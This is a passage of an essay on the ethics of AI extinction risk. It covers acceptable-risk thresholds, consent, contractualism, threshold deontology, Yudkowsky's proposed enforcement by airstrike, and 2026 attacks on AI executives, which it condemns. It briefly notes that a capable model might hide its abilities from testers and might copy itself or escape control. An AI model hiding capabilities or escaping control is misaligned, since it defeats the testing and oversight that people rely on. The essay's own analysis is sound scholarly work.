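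The odds are unknown, and Häggström wants companies to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their present tests can do this. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, a capable model might hide its abilities from them, and they have to run it before they know whether running it is safe. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but that the question needed further research. This reminds Häggström of the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere, which also ended with a call for more work.

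Häggström accepts some risk. He would let the driver try a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone. Crossing a street is probably more likely than that to start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. The limit on acceptable risk must be somewhere above 10⁻³⁰, and people disagree about where.

### The Faust parameter

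In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, called such a limit the "Faust parameter". He defined it as the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%.

Some readers took this as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was only the risk he would accept, then gave an estimate that happened to be about the same. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He already thought that war, climate change and other dangers made the chance of a catastrophe this century much higher than 2%, so he favoured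 continuing AI research with extreme caution.

Häggström uses the Faust parameter more broadly, to mean the highest risk of extinction at which someone would still let AI development continue. That is a different bargain from Aaronson's, which was a single gamble that would answer every great question. A company releasing a model can't promise to answer any of them.

Häggström also warns against applying the limit to each release separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it should be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new model from OpenAI's competitors. Suppose the risks are independent. The chance of surviving 35 releases is then

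0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%.

| Number of releases | Chance of survival at 2% risk each | Chance of survival at 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 35 | 49% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700. The same difficulty arose with the two skiers, where a limit permitted either shot alone but not both.

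The risks may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current training methods will produce a deadly model once computers are powerful enough, and a 98% chance that they never will. The total risk then stays at 2% however many models companies release. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence, and since each new model is usually more capable than the last, a series of safe releases is only weak evidence that the next one will be safe. In either case, the limit has to cover all companies together. If each company treats 2% as its own allowance, the public faces a much larger risk than any of them thinks acceptable.

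### Who can consent for eight billion people?

Each person can set their own Faust parameter, but anyone who took Aaronson's gamble would expose everyone else to the risk too. In medicine, doctors ask for informed consent, and patients can refuse. In *Informed Consent Out of Context*, Hansson (2006) doubts that this works for projects that affect large numbers of people. Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all 8 billion would agree would be about one in 3,000. But if a majority can overrule the people who refuse, those people are exposed to the risk without their consent.

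Hansson's approach starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. Society may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving can meet this condition, since each driver endangers the others and benefits from the same freedom. AI would meet it more easily if the people it endangered also shared in its profits and cures. One could also give people more say the more they have at stake. Since extinction threatens everyone, this would come close to one vote each, although the young have more years to lose and the sick have more to gain from AI.

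When people asked who gave OpenAI the right to release language models to an unsuspecting world, Aaronson replied that nobody had given the inventors of printing, cars or radio permission either. He also asked what right anyone had to take the models away. He is correct that societies have rarely asked for consent before adopting a technology. They have instead relied on fixing problems later, as they did with speed limits and seat belts for cars, but nobody could fix the problem after extinction.

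Häggström concludes that companies need democratic approval even though they can't get everyone's consent. He thinks they would need it even if nobody died, because AI could transform every kind of work. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in 2025 he thought neither condition was met. On Häggström's blog, one reader said he would accept a 1% risk of extinction for the benefits of superintelligence and would seriously consider 20%. The reply was that other people should at least be asked. Even a perfect national election would leave out most of the people at risk, since Americans are only about 4% of those an American company might endanger.

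### The strongest complaint

Contractualists judge a policy by the objections individuals could raise to it rather than by how many people would vote for it. Many of them compare the strongest complaint any one person has against the policy with the strongest individual complaint against each alternative. They don't add up weaker complaints from other people.

The philosopher Emma Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates the appeal of this with another runaway train. A bystander can pull a lever to stop the train before it hits a man lying unconscious on the track, but stopping it will make all the passengers late. It seems she must pull the lever however many passengers there are. If a million people are each ten minutes late, they lose 19 years in total, but no single person loses 19 years, so none has a complaint as strong as the man's.

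Curran then applies the idea to AI. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve the risk, which saves

100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives

on average. Expected value favours the research, but Curran argues that contractualism favours the patients.

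Bastian Steuwer explains that contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints as they stand before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, the treatment would raise each patient's chance of survival from almost nothing to almost 100%, while the research would lower each citizen's risk of death by only one in 2 million. Any one patient therefore has a much stronger complaint than any one citizen.

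Some contractualists allow complaints to add up if they are similar enough in strength. They might save ten people from complete paralysis rather than one from death. Curran doubts that tiny risks are similar enough to count this way. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road, and crossing carries a very small risk of a fatal accident. He must still cross. She argues that if a tiny risk doesn't excuse Harry from helping, then tiny risks can't compete with a patient's near-certain death, even when millions of people face them.

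Curran argues that the patients still have the stronger complaints when complaints are compared after the outcome, because an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million citizens or none of them. If each citizen faced a separate risk instead, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it, and the 50 it saved would have complaints as strong as the patients'. But because the risk is shared, Arthur will almost certainly save nobody, so he can't tell the ten patients that he is letting them die to save 50 others. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's complaint by the small chance that the research makes any difference.

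One could instead add up the citizens' complaints first and discount the total afterwards. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. The route saves many passengers time but creates a minute risk that a plane will fall on him. If we compare his death with the passengers' lost time before allowing for how unlikely his death is, no amount of time saved could justify the route.

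She doesn't conclude that Arthur must fund the treatment. She thinks a good moral theory should require stopping the train for the unconscious man and at least permit work against catastrophes, but there may be no theory that consistently does both. In a related chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

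Her argument depends on how much an action lowers the risk, not on how large the risk is to begin with. It therefore applies to most donors, but not necessarily to governments. If crossing the road carried a 10% chance of death, many people would excuse Harry for staying where he was. By the same test, a policy that removed a 10% risk of extinction would address 8 billion complaints, all serious enough to be added together.

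Comparing complaints one by one can also favor risking everyone's life to save one person. Suppose a patient will certainly die unless a company releases an AI that can cure her, but the release carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Her complaint against delay is nearly a hundred times as strong as anyone else's complaint against the release. A contractualist who never adds up complaints would release the AI, even though this means 80 million expected deaths. The contractualist could avoid this by following Foot and holding that being killed is a stronger complaint than not being saved, but the complaint about being killed would have to be about a hundred times as strong.

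This raises Fried's objection again: contractualists must either count lives or forbid almost every useful activity, depending on what people know when they judge a rule. She borrows a case from the philosopher John Taurek, in which a rescuer can reach either five people on one rock or one person on another. Someone who doesn't yet know which rock she will be on will want the rescuer to save the five, because she is five times as likely to be among them. Once she learns that she is alone on the other rock, she will almost certainly want something else. Curran's discounting avoids forbidding so much, since it lets the planes fly over the island, but it also means that a small chance of killing everybody hardly counts.

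### A lawsuit against five companies

Four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

The suit accuses the companies of breaking a California law on unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. It cites cyberattacks by AI systems and company leaders' warnings that AI might destroy humanity. The nonprofits also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. This matters because private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and nobody can show such a loss from an extinction that hasn't happened. The headline of the plaintiffs' announcement,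 Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

A court order would protect people who never agreed to the risk, but it would also bind people who want the technology, without their agreement. Congress has a better claim to decide for both groups. The Democrats won control of Congress nine days before the suit, and Swenson reports that they stress the need to regulate AI. That election was closer to the kind Häggström wanted, although people also voted on many other issues.

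### When do moral constraints give way?

Regulation ultimately relies on force, and some proposals for preventing extinction would involve killing people. A moral constraint forbids treating people in certain ways even when doing so would produce a better outcome. Many philosophers who accept such constraints don't think they are absolute. Robert Nozick, a defender of individual rights, left open in 1974 whether one might violate them to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror".

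Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, think you may not kill an innocent person to save two others, but you may if enough lives depend on it. In the simplest version of this view, the threshold is the same for every constraint. In another, it is higher for more serious wrongs, so it takes fewer lives to justify breaking someone's arm than killing him.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any threshold looks arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, you must let 999 people die rather than kill one person, but you may kill that person to save 1,000. A defender can answer that the boundary is vague, like the one between a hill and a mountain, but that some cases still lie clearly on one side of it.

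Human extinction would lie beyond any plausible threshold. But if a mere chance of extinction were enough, a threshold deontologist would have no constraints left, because almost anything might conceivably save the world. Pascal's mugger could talk her into murder. She should instead count the lives that the harmful act itself can be expected to save. If the act lowers the risk from p₀ to p₁ and the threshold is T lives, it has to satisfy

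(p₀ − p₁) × N > T.

If the threshold is a million lives and the population is 8 billion, the act must lower the risk of extinction by more than one in 8,000, and it must be the least harmful way of doing so. An international treaty might meet both conditions, but it is hard to think of anything one person could do by force that would.

### The ticking bomb

The best-known argument for breaking a constraint in an emergency concerns torture. A terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city, the police have caught him, and only torture will make him reveal where it is before it explodes. Most people who accept this description agree that the police may torture him.

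The philosopher Henry Shue conceded in 1978 that torture might be justified in a case like this, but warned that artificial cases make bad ethics. In a later essay, *Torture in Dreamland*, he described two ways the story misleads. It adds convenient features that real cases lack: the police have the right man, he will quickly tell the truth, and the situation will never arise again. It also leaves out unwelcome features of real torture: torturers need training, and an organisation that knows how to torture is unlikely to do it only in exceptional cases.

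David Luban, a philosopher of law, pressed the point about certainty in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). In practice, the police suspect a plot and hold a man who may know something about it. A 1% chance of saving a thousand people would save ten lives on average. Luban asks whether the police may then torture up to nine people for that chance. Someone who accepted torture in the original case because it would save more people than it harmed has no obvious reason to say no.

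Luban's version, like the uncertain trolley, weighs a definite harm against a possible disaster. He and Shue show that a person's willingness to harm somebody when the outcomes are known is poor evidence for what officials are justified in doing, year after year, with doubtful information. Neither shows that a government should ignore unlikely disasters.

### Enforcing a ban by force

In a March 2023 essay in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide, indefinite ban on training large AI models. Governments would track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden computing cluster, he wanted other states to be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

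Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so on his view an effective ban would pass any threshold. The calculation is harder for someone less sure. Suppose an airstrike carries a 1% risk of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. That is 10 million expected deaths, so to prevent more deaths than it causes, the strike has to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. If killing people is ten times as bad as failing to save them, it has to lower the risk by more than 1.25 points.

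Shue's criticisms apply to several parts of the plan. Intelligence agencies would have to identify the right building and know what its owners were training there. They can be badly wrong about such things, as they were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Destroying one cluster would achieve little if another were running elsewhere. States would also need inspectors, surveillance and the readiness to strike again for as long as the ban lasted, so the strike would not be a single exceptional act.

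But enforcing a treaty differs from torture, which Shue originally objected to because it attacks someone who is defenceless. A government that knows the rule can avoid the strike by shutting its cluster down, in which case nobody dies. The people building the system also differ from the workman on the side track, because they are helping to create the danger. Cleaners and neighbours are much more like him, which is a reason to try sanctions, warnings and sabotage without casualties before any bombing.

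So threshold deontology could support Yudkowsky's proposal if the risk is high, the ban would greatly reduce it, and gentler measures have failed. Those are large assumptions, and the last two concern politics and war, where AI expertise has limited use.

### Attacks on people who work in AI

Yudkowsky proposed that states act openly under an agreement. In 2026 some people instead threatened or attacked individuals. On 10 April somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that police found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. Prosecutors charged a man from Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. By June police were looking for a possible accomplice, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator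 In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. He said he had come to warn someone, and the incident ended without violence. Ellis and colleagues also describe an online threat against the children of Anthropic's employees.

Such attacks fail every version of the test. A company can replace an executive, and its rivals would carry on in the meantime. An attack might also discredit everyone who wants regulation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a killing has a 1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point and a 2% chance of raising it by the same amount. It would then add 80,000 expected deaths to the one it causes for certain. Even if the odds were better, the attacker would be acting like Foot's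 judge, who has an innocent man executed because of how other people will react.

Peaceful campaigners have not needed a theory of how large a danger must be to justify harming people. PauseAI, a group that wants an international halt, commits its volunteers to lawful, non-violent protest. Other activists have broken the law without hurting anyone. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office in August, which ended when police removed 13 students. Such a sit-in slightly inconveniences the people who work there, and the protesters accept the punishment themselves.

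### Could utilitarians accept extinction?

People who want to build AI can also decide that a large enough benefit justifies endangering others. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accuses utilitarians at AI companies of this. He criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being, regardless of which species enjoys it. If AIs could be conscious, far happier than people and far more numerous, a utilitarian might prefer a universe full of them.

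Maximising expected value could lead to recklessness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping humans in charge guarantees a future worth 1 unit, while handing control to AIs has a 10% chance of producing a future worth 1,000 units and a 90% chance of ending in human extinction and nothing of value. Handing over control then has an expected value of 100 units, so the immense stakes, usually a reason for caution, become a reason to take the risk.

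Hendrycks cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that discusses giving 99.99% of resources to such AIs and the rest to humans. He accepts that perhaps none of the utilitarians he has in mind want humans to die out, but worries that they might risk it if the public voted to keep AI under human control and they thought this would waste an enormously better future. He also points out that many influential people at Anthropic and other companies have ties to effective altruism, which he considers close to utilitarianism. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

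This is weak evidence of a plot, because Critch's figure is one person's guess and having friends in a movement doesn't show what someone would do in a crisis. But the attitude does exist. While at OpenAI, Aaronson wrote that if it came to a war between humans and a superintelligence, he didn't yet know which side he would be on. He was thinking of the bullies who had persecuted clever children like him, not making a utilitarian calculation.

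Utilitarians have several answers. An AI that escaped control would pursue whatever goals it had, which probably wouldn't include anyone's happiness, so a utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to make AI safe first. Nobody knows whether AIs can be happy. Effective altruists have also spent years trying to prevent human extinction. Finally, an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a theory. Slave owners, for example, would have disliked what impartial concern for everyone implied about slavery.

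Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of those we are more closely connected to. It explains why parents may put their own children first. Critics reply that it could also excuse people for caring less about other nations or races.

Moral views other than Eigenism also reject the gamble. A rule against imposing grave risks on people who haven't agreed to them would forbid it, however good the possible future. Threshold deontology, as its defenders usually understand it, wouldn't permit it either, because it allows constraints to be broken to prevent a disaster, but not to make the world better than it is now.

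Hendrycks suggests that the American government might eventually block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. That would penalise people for beliefs most of them would never act on, and miss anyone reckless for other reasons. Requiring several people and an outside auditor to approve each release would restrain a dangerous employee whatever their philosophy.
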